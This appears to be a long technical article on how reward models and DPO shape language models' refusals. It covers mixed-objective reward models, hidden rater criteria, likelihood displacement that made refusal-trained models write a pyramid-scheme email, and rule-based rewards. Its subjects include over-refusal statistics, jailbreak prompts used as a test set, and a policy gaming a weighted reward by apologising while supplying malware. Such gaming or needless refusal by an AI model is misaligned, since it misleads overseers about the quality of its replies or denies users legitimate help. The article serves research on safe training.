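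Two of the tasks come from XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting over-refusal. A model should refuse some of these prompts and answer the others, which only sound alarming. The last two columns below are plain averages of the accuracies that Tanwar and Atanasova report for each task.

| Training pairs | XSTest, should refuse | XSTest, should answer | 17 helpfulness tasks | 8 harmlessness tasks |
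|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 12% | 91% | 51% | 31% |
| Harmlessness only | 99% | 6% | 44% | 71% |
| Both | 86% | 64% | 50% | 61% |

The models trained on only one set learned little more than a blanket preference. Those trained on harmlessness scored the refusal higher for almost every request, and those trained on helpfulness scored it lower. Both average about 52% across the two XSTest columns. The mixed models average 75%, because only they were trained on both requests that deserve an answer and requests that don't.

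Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise a less favourable measure, retention. They take the test items that at least one of the two single-objective models gets right and calculate the fraction that the mixed model also gets right. Average retention is 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks, which they interpret as limited transfer of what the specialised models learned.

This comparison is very demanding because the two specialised models often make opposite choices, so one of them is right on most items. Retention is therefore close to the mixed models' plain accuracy, which was about 50% and 61%. The mixed models scored only about one point below the helpfulness-only models on the helpfulness tasks, but ten points below the harmlessness-only models on the harmlessness tasks. Some of that loss looks serious. On one set of dangerous requests, the mixed models scored the refusal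 higher only 42% of the time, compared with 96% for the harmlessness-only models.

The mixed models also produced smaller score gaps between good and bad replies, even when they ranked the replies correctly. Bai and colleagues had also found their mixed reward models slightly under-confident. Contradictory labels should have roughly this effect under the Bradley–Terry loss, because they look like disagreement between raters.

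Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the conflict inside the networks. In each model they selected the 10% of neurons (individual computing units) with the highest average activation on the relevant data. The helpfulness and harmlessness selections overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons unique to either selection lowered accuracy by little more than one point at most.

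In another test, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one and checked whether the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction. They scored agreement from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same). The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, and they conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. However, the average on helpfulness tasks was only −0.04, so nearly all the evidence for competition comes from the eight harmlessness tasks.

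When they switched off the selected neurons in the harmlessness-only models, accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on the XSTest prompts that deserve a refusal and rose from 6% to 33% on those that deserve an answer. They also argue from this pattern that neurons which serve one objective suppress the other, but a simpler explanation is that almost any damage to the score would move both accuracies towards 50%.

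It is unclear how much of this carries over to the reward models that companies use. The largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters, about a thirtieth the size of Anthropic's in 2022. It also lost the least accuracy from mixed training, scoring 73.2% on new HH-RLHF pairs against 74.5% and 73.8% for its specialised versions. The smallest SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters, scored 64.4% against 70.3% and 70.6%. The trend within SmolLM2 agrees with what Bai and colleagues found, but size doesn't explain everything, since GPT-2 Large lost more than GPT-2 Medium. Tanwar and Atanasova also didn't train any chat models, so the study doesn't show how the conflict would affect refusals in conversation.

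### Hidden criteria and the Borda count

A bigger network can't learn which standard applies unless the prompt or the replies indicate it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model with a single score learns when they don't. The paper uses "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's instructions or identity.

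Let $w(a,b)$ be the fraction of all labels, whatever their criterion, that prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$, and count a reply's match against itself as half a win. The Borda count of a reply, named after a voting rule, is its average win rate against the set $A$ of possible replies:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} w(a,b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank replies in exactly this order, if labels are unlimited, raters compare every pair equally often and the network can give each reply any score. The reason is short. At the lowest point of the Bradley–Terry loss its slope is zero, which means that for every reply $a$

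$$\sum_{b \in A} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \in A} w(a,b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually wins. The predicted number depends only on $r(a)$ and rises with it, so a reply with more actual wins must have a higher score.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful and the model has three possible replies: the harmful answer, a refusal that suggests safe alternatives, and a bare refusal. Raters who judge helpfulness rank them in that order, and raters who judge harmlessness rank them in reverse. A share $p$ of the labels comes from the helpfulness raters, and no rater makes mistakes. The table also gives invented utilities for how good each reply really is by each standard.

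| Reply | Helpfulness utility | Harmlessness utility | Wins against the other two | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 2p | p |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 − 0.1p |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 2(1 − p) | 1 − p |

The refusal with alternatives always gets exactly one win, because it beats the bare refusal for the helpfulness raters and the harmful answer for the harmlessness raters. It can never come first, because the harmful answer's $2p$ wins and the bare refusal's $2(1-p)$ wins can't both be below 1. If more than half the labels are about helpfulness, the harmful answer scores highest. If fewer than half are, the bare refusal scores highest, and at exactly half all three tie.

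The refusal with alternatives instead has the highest expected utility whenever $p$ is between about 0.11 and 0.82, because it is nearly as good as the best reply by either standard. At $p = 0.6$, its expected utility is 0.84, compared with 0.6 for the harmful answer and 0.4 for the bare refusal.

At $p = 0.6$, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for the harmful answer, 0 for the refusal with alternatives and −0.27 for the bare refusal. The gaps are small, but reinforcement learning can magnify them. If the reference model gives the three replies equal probability and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the harmful answer 93% of the time.

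A different way of fitting a score wouldn't help. Suppose the refusal with alternatives were a clumsy reply worth only 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. Both groups would still rank it in the middle, so every comparison would come out the same. But the reply would never have the highest expected utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of expected utilities from comparisons with hidden context. A single score could put the refusal with alternatives first, but the comparisons can't determine whether it belongs there.

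Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reply's Borda count equals its percentile within each criterion, averaged across criteria, so a reply that could get someone killed and one that is merely rude can both count as last place. In the example, lowering the harmful answer's harmlessness utility from 0 to −100 changes none of the labels.

The paper's example involves different users instead of different instructions. A college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The fitted score ranks replies about the grant lower, although the information helps the low-income minority far more than it bothers the majority. The paper adds that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so scoring replies by rank instead of utility isn't always a mistake.

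The result also depends on which replies raters see. Suppose raters also compare a scolding refusal with the three replies. Helpfulness raters put it last, and harmlessness raters put it above only the harmful answer. At $p = 0.6$, the refusal with alternatives now has 2 wins, the harmful answer and the bare refusal have 1.8 each, and the scolding refusal has 0.4. The winner has changed from the harmful answer to the refusal with alternatives, even though neither group ranks the added reply above third. A developer could therefore alter a model's refusals by adding a reply to the comparisons, without changing any rater's opinion.

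### What noisy raters reveal

So far the raters in this example have never made mistakes. Mistakes would help, because inconsistent choices contain some information about how strong a preference is, as in the earlier malware example. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, write the Bradley–Terry model with an extra parameter, here called $k$, for how reliably raters follow their utilities. A rater with utilities $u$ prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(k\,[u(a) - u(b)]\big)$. At $k = 0$ the choices are random, and as $k$ grows they approach perfect consistency.

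Here are the wins in the three-reply example when each group of raters follows this rule with its own utilities, again at $p = 0.6$.

| k | Helpfulness raters who prefer the harmful answer to the refusal with alternatives | Wins, harmful answer | Wins, refusal with alternatives | Wins, bare refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 1.04 | 1.30 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 88% | 1.13 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 98% | 1.19 | 1.06 | 0.75 |
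| No noise | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

With moderate noise, the refusal with alternatives ranks first, as it does by expected utility. Helpfulness raters value it only slightly less than the harmful answer (0.8 against 1), so some of them choose it, and these extra wins are enough to put it first. It stays first until $k$ reaches about 12, when roughly 91% of helpfulness raters prefer the harmful answer to it.

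When $k$ is small, $\sigma(kd)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + kd/4$ for a utility gap $d$. Each reply's wins then rise linearly with its expected utility, so the Borda order and the expected-utility order agree. For larger $k$ the curve flattens, and at $k = 10$ utility gaps of 0.8 and 1 both produce nearly unanimous choices. Noise therefore restores much more information about small utility gaps than about large ones, which is a problem if the large gaps are the dangerous ones.

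Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted score ranks replies by expected utility if hidden context only adds independent, identically distributed noise to each reply's utility. Switching between helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't meet this condition, because it moves the utilities of the harmful answer and the bare refusal in opposite directions.

Anthropic may also have lost some useful information by dropping the weakest preferences. Raters waver most on close calls, and in this example the refusal with alternatives ranks first because they waver.

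### When the prompt gives the criterion away

In HH-RLHF itself, though, the prompt usually shows which criterion the raters used. Most helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests for assistance, while most harmlessness prompts are deliberate attempts to elicit bad behaviour. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original labels, the models scored responses to harmful requests on harmlessness and responses to harmless ones on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues had suspected the same of their large models, and the mixed models' results on XSTest are consistent with it.

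To study the theorem's effect on real text, Siththaranjan and colleagues had to hide the criterion themselves. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard, so that the prompt no longer indicated which standard applied. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original rater, the two agreed 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with its crowdworkers. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a criterion is hidden, but it isn't evidence that the original dataset has the problem to the same degree.

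The objection is a good one for typical prompts, but it is weaker for prompts that could appear in either set, such as a question about medication doses. Someone trying to get around a model's refusals will also try to make a harmful request look like an ordinary one. Raters can also apply different standards under the same instruction. Some may regard a stern warning as responsible and others as condescending, and the prompt doesn't indicate which sort of rater produced the label. Hidden criteria could therefore matter more for tone than for the choice between writing malware and refusing.

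### Scoring each reply with a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single one. They call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss on a pair in which raters preferred $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2 + s(b)^2}}\right),$$

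where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. This is the probability that a random draw from $a$'s distribution beats a random draw from $b$'s. In the other version, the network spreads probability over ten evenly spaced levels. The spread is meant to represent disagreement between criteria, so it doesn't disappear with more data.

Developers can use a wide spread in scores as a warning that a dataset is mixed. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between replies, and attribute the rest to hidden context. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the share from differences between replies was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined.

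A developer can also use the spread to change the reward, replacing a reply's average score with a pessimistic one, such as the 1st percentile of its distribution. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, that is $\mu - 2.33s$, which amounts to reward shaping with a penalty for disagreement. A reply that is decent by both standards then scores higher than one that is excellent by one and terrible by the other.

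The researchers tested this with Llama-2-7B as the reward model. They used 187 prompts that other researchers had written to get around chat models' refusals. Each prompt came with one safe reply and one unsafe reply, and they measured how often the reward model scored the unsafe one higher. They also measured its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs.

| Score | Training labels | Unsafe reply scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
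|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single number | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single number | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels, average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The ten-level version with the pessimistic score roughly halved the single-number model's failures, from about 47 prompts to 25, without learning which standard lay behind each label. It lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The other version reduced failures from 47 prompts to 38, which could be partly luck. Without the pessimistic rule, both distributional models did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The researchers did not train a chat model against any of these scores. During such training, the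 chat model could find unsafe replies to which the reward model wrongly gives a narrow spread.

Comparisons also don't fully determine the method's distributions, and more data can't solve this problem. In the three-reply example with $p = 0.6$, the harmful answer beats each refusal 60% of the time, and the refusal with alternatives beats the bare one 60% of the time. Both of the following ten-level models reproduce those figures exactly.

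| Reply | Levels in model 1 | Levels in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 10 (60%) or 1 (40%) | always 5 |
| Refusal with alternatives | always 5 | 7 (40%) or 3 (60%) |
| Bare refusal | 10 (40%) or 1 (60%) | 9 (40%) or 1 (60%) |

Both models fit the comparisons perfectly, but selecting by the pessimistic score gives the refusal with alternatives under model 1 and the harmful answer under model 2. The experiment suggests that real networks, which learn from many prompts at once, tend to end up closer to model 1, although the loss doesn't guarantee this.

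Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues criticise the method for estimating each reply's distribution separately, which loses the fact that the same raters like the harmful answer and dislike the bare refusal. They think this matters little for chat models, where a developer needs to know only how risky a single reply is, but more for tasks with a sequence of decisions. They propose learning a set of reward functions instead, each satisfying a different group of compatible preferences.

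Even that wouldn't identify the two original groups in the three-reply example, because raters with four different rankings, in the right proportions, would produce the same percentages. Recording which instruction produced each label removes the ambiguity and lets developers fit a separate score to each standard, as Meta did for Llama 2 and as Safe RLHF does.

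## Training a model to refuse with preference pairs alone

Many people can tell that a reply is condescending but could not write a rule that detects condescension. Preference pairs suit tone because a labeller only has to judge which reply is better. OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness, where many different answers would be acceptable. It also lists compliance with legal, ethical and safety standards as a use.

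The worked example uses a fictional company, Good Vibes Corp, that wants cheerful customer support. OpenAI had GPT-4.1 mini answer each question twice, once as an "outrageously friendly" agent and once as a terse one with no empathy, and marked the friendly answer as better. Of the 500 resulting pairs, 400 were for training. A grader scored the tone of replies from 0 to 4, and the untrained model averaged 2.5.

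This example weakens the argument a little, because OpenAI described the tone in words, both in its instructions to the friendly agent and in the grader's rubric. The rubric gives a score of 4 for several upbeat phrases, emojis or exclamations and 1 for a correct, businesslike answer. A developer could have used that score as a reward, though a policy trained on it might well overuse emojis. Pairs have a clearer advantage when the people choosing between replies can't say what they are looking for.

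OpenAI is now closing the service that the guide describes. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026. Since July 2, only customers who have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have had access, and nobody will be able to start a new job from January 6, 2027. The closure covers every self-serve fine-tuning method, so it is not a judgement on DPO. While the service runs, OpenAI tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks any that fails too often, according to its DPO documentation. This check is useful after DPO because preference pairs don't specify how many unsafe replies are too many.

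### A refusal dataset made mostly of refusals

Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most such requests. The researchers took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and used 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the researchers marked refusals as preferred. When both replies had the same label, a general-purpose reward model chose the preferred one.

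After one pass through the data, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on the prompts held out for testing. The training data didn't reward helpfulness, so helpfulness can't explain the drop.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so most of the data compared one refusal with another. Llama refused 74.4% of the time overall. A pair with one refusal and one compliant reply adds half as much to that rate as a pair of two refusals, so mixed pairs can have made up at most about 9% of the dataset. This share may be slightly off, because the researchers measured the refusal rate with less random sampling than they used to generate the pairs.

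One of Llama's prompts was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. The preferred and rejected replies were both refusals with an offer to help with something else, but after training, the model wrote the email. The preferred reply was a refusal to write an email encouraging women to join such a scheme, while the rejected reply was a refusal to help with a pyramid scheme.

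A developer who wants refusals to contain a brief apology instead of a lecture will collect pairs in which both replies refuse, much like the pairs in this experiment. The results suggest that training on such pairs can make a model comply. Razin and colleagues also trained the models on only the pairs with two refusals and, separately, on only the pairs with two compliant replies. Refusal rates fell in both cases, as they had with the full dataset.

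### How both replies can become less likely

The earlier "No" and "Never" example from OLMo-1B showed that the DPO loss can improve while both replies become less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred replies' log-probability while the loss improves.

A small calculation shows how a step meant to raise the preferred reply can lower it. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred reply's log-probability, which is the direction in which to move the network's weights to make that reply more likely. Let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected reply. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$, so for a small step

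$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; \lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \;\propto\; g_w\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2.$$

Subtracting the rejected reply's change in log-probability from the preferred reply's gives $\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is never negative, so the gap never shrinks, even when both log-probabilities fall. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1 and $g_l$ points the same way but is twice as long. The preferred reply's log-probability then changes by $1-2=-1$ and the rejected reply's by $2-4=-2$, so the gap grows by 1.

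Two refusals of the same request share many words and much of the network's internal processing, so making one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. The lost probability moves to other responses, and the network's geometry determines which ones. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. It then scores each possible next token by multiplying this list, entry by entry, with the token's own list (its unembedding) and adding up the results. Tokens with higher scores are more likely.

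Suppose that a model can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes", and that each answer's unembedding has two entries. We use invented values, with $(2,1)$ for "No" and $(3,2)$ for "Never". The preference pair has "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. If the unembeddings stay fixed, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never", which is $(2,1)-(3,2)=(-1,-1)$. Here is the effect of moving it by exactly that amount.

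| Answer | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (3, 2) | −5 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

"No" is now about 126 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has improved, but the model outputs "Yes". In this example the first entry roughly measures denial, and "Never" has more of it than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving away from denial and toward "Yes".

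Real unembeddings have far more entries, but Razin and colleagues found a similar pattern. They took the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" and separated it into a part along "No" and a part perpendicular to it. In Gemma-2B the lengths were 0.16 and 3.14, so almost none of the push was towards "No". They also prove that, with one pair of single-token answers, the preferred answer can't lose probability if only the unembeddings change. The drop in probability comes from moving the hidden embedding, which every answer shares.

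### One prompt, one-word answers

The OLMo-1B result comes from a test of this mechanism on real models. Each prompt gave a statement, such as that the ends justify the means, and asked whether the model would say it. After a round of supervised training, the researchers ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt at a time.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Largest fall in preferred answer | Notable gains |
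|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | variants of Yes |

When "Yes" was preferred over "No", Llama-3-8B lost almost all of its probability for "Yes", but that probability moved to variants of "Yes" with different capitals or spacing, which no user would mind. The harmful shifts in the table all come from pairs whose answers mean nearly the same thing.

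The shifts towards the opposite answer didn't last. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, a lower-case "no" with a space before it had gained 0.90, and at the end of training the model was again giving versions of "no". In Gemma-2B, "Yeah" was among the three biggest gainers in only one run out of ten. So this experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite answer, but it doesn't show that the model will stay there. Real fine-tuning often stops after a single pass through the data, though, so a temporary shift could survive in the finished model.

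These results also complicate OpenAI's advice to train on preferred replies before starting DPO. OpenAI says this stabilises training because the model already favours correct replies. In OLMo-1B, however, "No" fell only from 0.98 to 0.85 when the researchers skipped the supervised stage. The comparison shows that supervised training beforehand doesn't always prevent displacement. It doesn't refute the advice, though, because the supervised stage was unusual: it assigned each prompt a random answer from a short list of similar ones.

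### Measuring whether two replies are too similar

For longer replies, Razin and colleagues propose the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Take the hidden embedding that the model uses to predict each token of the preferred reply and add them up to get $H_w$. Do the same for the rejected reply to get $H_l$. The score is then

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l) = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

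The score has the same form as the earlier expression for the change in the preferred reply, but with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score means the model represents the two replies similarly, and training on the pair should lower the preferred reply's probability. The exact theory gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient, while the score sets them all to one. This is a rough simplification, since about 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

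To see whether the score works anyway, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two general-purpose preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a fresh copy of the model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred replies lost, without exception. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred replies gained probability. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the losses, although other researchers had suggested it. So two refusals with quite different wording can still be a bad pair if the model represents them alike.

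The score also tends to be high when the rejected reply is longer than the preferred one. The Good Vibes pairs are probably fairly safe, because their preferred replies are chatty and their rejected ones curt. Preferring a brief apology to a long lecture looks riskier, because the preferred reply is shorter and both replies refuse. To remove the effect of length, Razin and colleagues also define a version that averages over tokens instead of summing, which they used to filter the refusal data. Even with this version, pairs with two refusals or two compliant replies still tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

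### Filtering, supervised terms and better pairs

Razin and colleagues tested three changes to the refusal training. In one they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. In another they kept all the pairs and added a supervised term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

The extra term rewards the model for giving the preferred reply a high probability, regardless of the other reply's probability. In the small-step calculation, it adds a positive amount, $\lambda\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, to the change in the preferred reply's log-probability. The third change was to use "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench. Various other models had written the replies, and human labellers had identified one reply in each pair as a refusal and the other as compliant.

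| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large fall |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised term |

A fall of 48.1 in log-probability makes a reply about $10^{21}$ times less likely. This is a very large change for a reply that training was supposed to encourage, but it doesn't mean the model stopped refusing, because any exact sentence is improbable to begin with.

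The most surprising result is in the last row, where the preferred replies still lost a great deal of probability after filtering, yet the models refused more often. Likelihood displacement still occurred, but filtering changed where the probability went, presumably to other refusals, much as "Yes" lost probability to "yes" when the rejected answer was "No".

Filtering also changed how long the models trained. The filter kept 5% of roughly 370 training pairs, or about 18, which fit in a single batch of 32. By the paper's settings, the filtered run therefore updated the weights once, while plain DPO updated them about twelve times. Results were similar when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, or about two updates, but refusals fell when they kept more. Stopping early may explain some of the benefit, but it can't explain all of it, because refusals rose and stopping early would at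 best have left them unchanged.

The gold pairs raise a similar problem. They came from other models, they always paired a refusal with a compliant reply, and the researchers trained on them at a fifth of the learning rate. Any of these differences could have helped, so the result doesn't show that replies from other models are safer in general.

For a developer who cares about tone, the supervised term may be more practical than filtering out pairs with two refusals, because those pairs show which style of refusal is preferred. However, the supervised term pulls the model towards the exact replies in the dataset, so those replies have to be good.

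### How general is the failure?

Both chat models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the training set contained only a few hundred prompts, all unsafe. Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO always has this effect, and they point out that developers have used it successfully to train many models. With IPO, the variant with a bounded target for the gap, the preferred replies lost even more log-probability than with DPO, 73.4 for Gemma and 65.9 for Llama.

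In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) took base models from eight open families, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3, taught them to follow instructions, and then ran DPO on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. DPO made the models much harder to provoke into unsafe replies on four benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench, but it also increased over-refusal and made their answers to ordinary requests worse. The increase in over-refusal is the reverse of what happened to Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

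Likelihood displacement still occurred, at least in Gemma 2, the model for which Cherednichenko and Klypa plot it. The preferred replies became much less likely during DPO training, yet the model became safer. Differences between the two studies' models and data could explain this. Razin and colleagues started with models that already refused most unsafe requests and used the models' own replies, which produced many near-identical refusals. The later study used models without safety training and pairs from an existing dataset. With more contrast between safe and unsafe replies, the probability lost by the preferred replies would tend to move towards refusals, possibly including refusals of harmless requests.

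Raising $\beta$, the coefficient that holds the policy near the reference model, may not reliably limit displacement. DPO applies $\beta$ to the gap between the two replies, so it doesn't penalise a fall in probability that they share. OpenAI describes a high $\beta$ as the conservative setting, but Cherednichenko and Klypa found that changing $\beta$ in DPO didn't predictably limit how far Llama 3.1 drifted. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, the quality of the model's answers collapsed.

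Their own method, Suan, penalises each reply's drift separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}} \log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The penalty is zero when a reply is as likely as it was under the reference model, and grows as the reply becomes more or less likely. If both log-probabilities fall by 48, the DPO loss doesn't change, but the penalty rises from 0 to about 47. Cherednichenko and Klypa report that Suan came close to DPO's harmlessness with less over-refusal and better answers. They chose Suan's settings by testing several on measures of helpfulness, harmlessness and compliance. The rival methods used the default settings from their original papers, so the comparison probably favours Suan somewhat.

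Collecting new pairs during training, as online DPO does, should also help. Razin and colleagues had each model write its replies only once, before training began, so Llama's training pairs still consisted mostly of refusals when it was complying with two-thirds of the requests. New pairs would have included some of its compliant replies paired with refusals. This works only while the model still gives both kinds of reply to the same prompt, because if it always complies, every new pair contains two compliant replies.

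### Missing information and misdirected training

The same networks refused more often after DPO training on the filtered pairs, so the failure wasn't caused by an inability to represent a policy that refuses more. The result also shows that training with the DPO loss can produce such a policy.

A large part of the problem is identification, because pairs with two refusals don't rank either one against compliance. This is the missing-comparison problem from the four-reply example, here in a dataset meant to produce only refusals. Gold pairs add some of the missing information by always ranking a refusal above compliance, and the supervised term adds some by making the refusal likely in absolute terms.

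Filtering produced a better model even though the filtered pairs were a subset of the original ones, so missing information can't explain the improvement. The full dataset already included pairs in which a refusal beat a compliant reply, but training on them together with hundreds of near-identical pairs didn't produce the intended behavior. The data allowed a bad solution, and the shared embeddings led training to it.

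A developer who wants gentler refusals should include pairs where a refusal is preferred to compliance, as well as pairs where a gentle refusal is preferred to a harsh one. It also helps to track the refusal rate and the log-probability of the preferred replies during training, because the loss can keep falling while the model becomes less safe.

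## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for refusals and their tone

A developer who can describe the right kind of refusal can write the description as rules, have a language model check each reply against them, and use the results as reward, rather than relying on preference pairs to imply the description. Mu and colleagues built such a system, partly because human labels kept going wrong in unexpected ways. For instance, when annotators ranked replies to messages about self-harm, some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to someone in another country. Fixing this sort of problem often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

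### From a written policy to yes-or-no questions

The system of Mu and colleagues starts with a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category a response type: hard refusal, soft refusal or comply. For instance, the model should give a soft refusal to someone who says they want to end their life, but it should comply when a user asks for a story whose main character dies by suicide.

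The researchers then broke the desired behaviour into 21 propositions, which are statements about a reply that are either true or false. Examples are that the reply contains a short apology, states an inability to comply, is judgmental, or gently encourages the user to seek help. The same proposition can count for a reply under one response type and against it under another. For example, a soft refusal must encourage the user to get professional help, but a hard refusal shouldn't. The policy also explicitly bars a soft refusal from listing specific resources, such as a hotline, or telling the user that they "must" do something.

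The researchers used many small questions because they had found language models more accurate at answering these than at rating a reply against a long policy. A model called the grader reads the prompt and the reply, and the system records the probability that it answers "yes" to each question. They chose a grader they had trained only to be helpful, because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

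Let $\phi_i(x,y)$ be the grader's probability that proposition $i$ is true of reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $R_{\text{RM}}$ is the score of an ordinary reward model and each $w_i$ is a weight. The reward model came from pairs that annotators had judged on helpfulness alone, with no unsafe requests among them. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, it gave perfect refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed content much the same scores. The weighted sum therefore has to do nearly all the work of separating them.

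### Scoring two refusals by hand

Suppose the user asks for malware again, and compare a brief refusal with a scolding one. The weights, probabilities and helpfulness scores below are invented.

| | Weight | Brief refusal | Scolding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | +1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| States an inability to comply | +1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Is judgmental | −2 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Contains disallowed content | −4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
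| Weighted sum | | 1.89 | −0.07 |
| Helpfulness score | | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total reward | | 2.29 | 0.83 |

The scolding refusal has the higher helpfulness score here, perhaps because it is longer, but the rule against judgmental language gives the brief refusal the higher total reward. With $\beta = 1$, the helpfulness score alone would multiply the brief refusal's probability relative to the scolding one by 0.6, compared with the reference model. The total reward multiplies it by 4.3. A developer who thinks scolding is a worse fault can change the rule's weight from −2 to −4, which widens the gap in total reward from 1.46 to 3.32 without any new labels.

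Because the weights are added together, a reply can reduce the penalty for supplying malware by also apologising and claiming that it can't help. If the grader is certain about each proposition, such a reply scores 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, compared with −4 for malware without the apology or the claim. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of weighted sums, in which a reply can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

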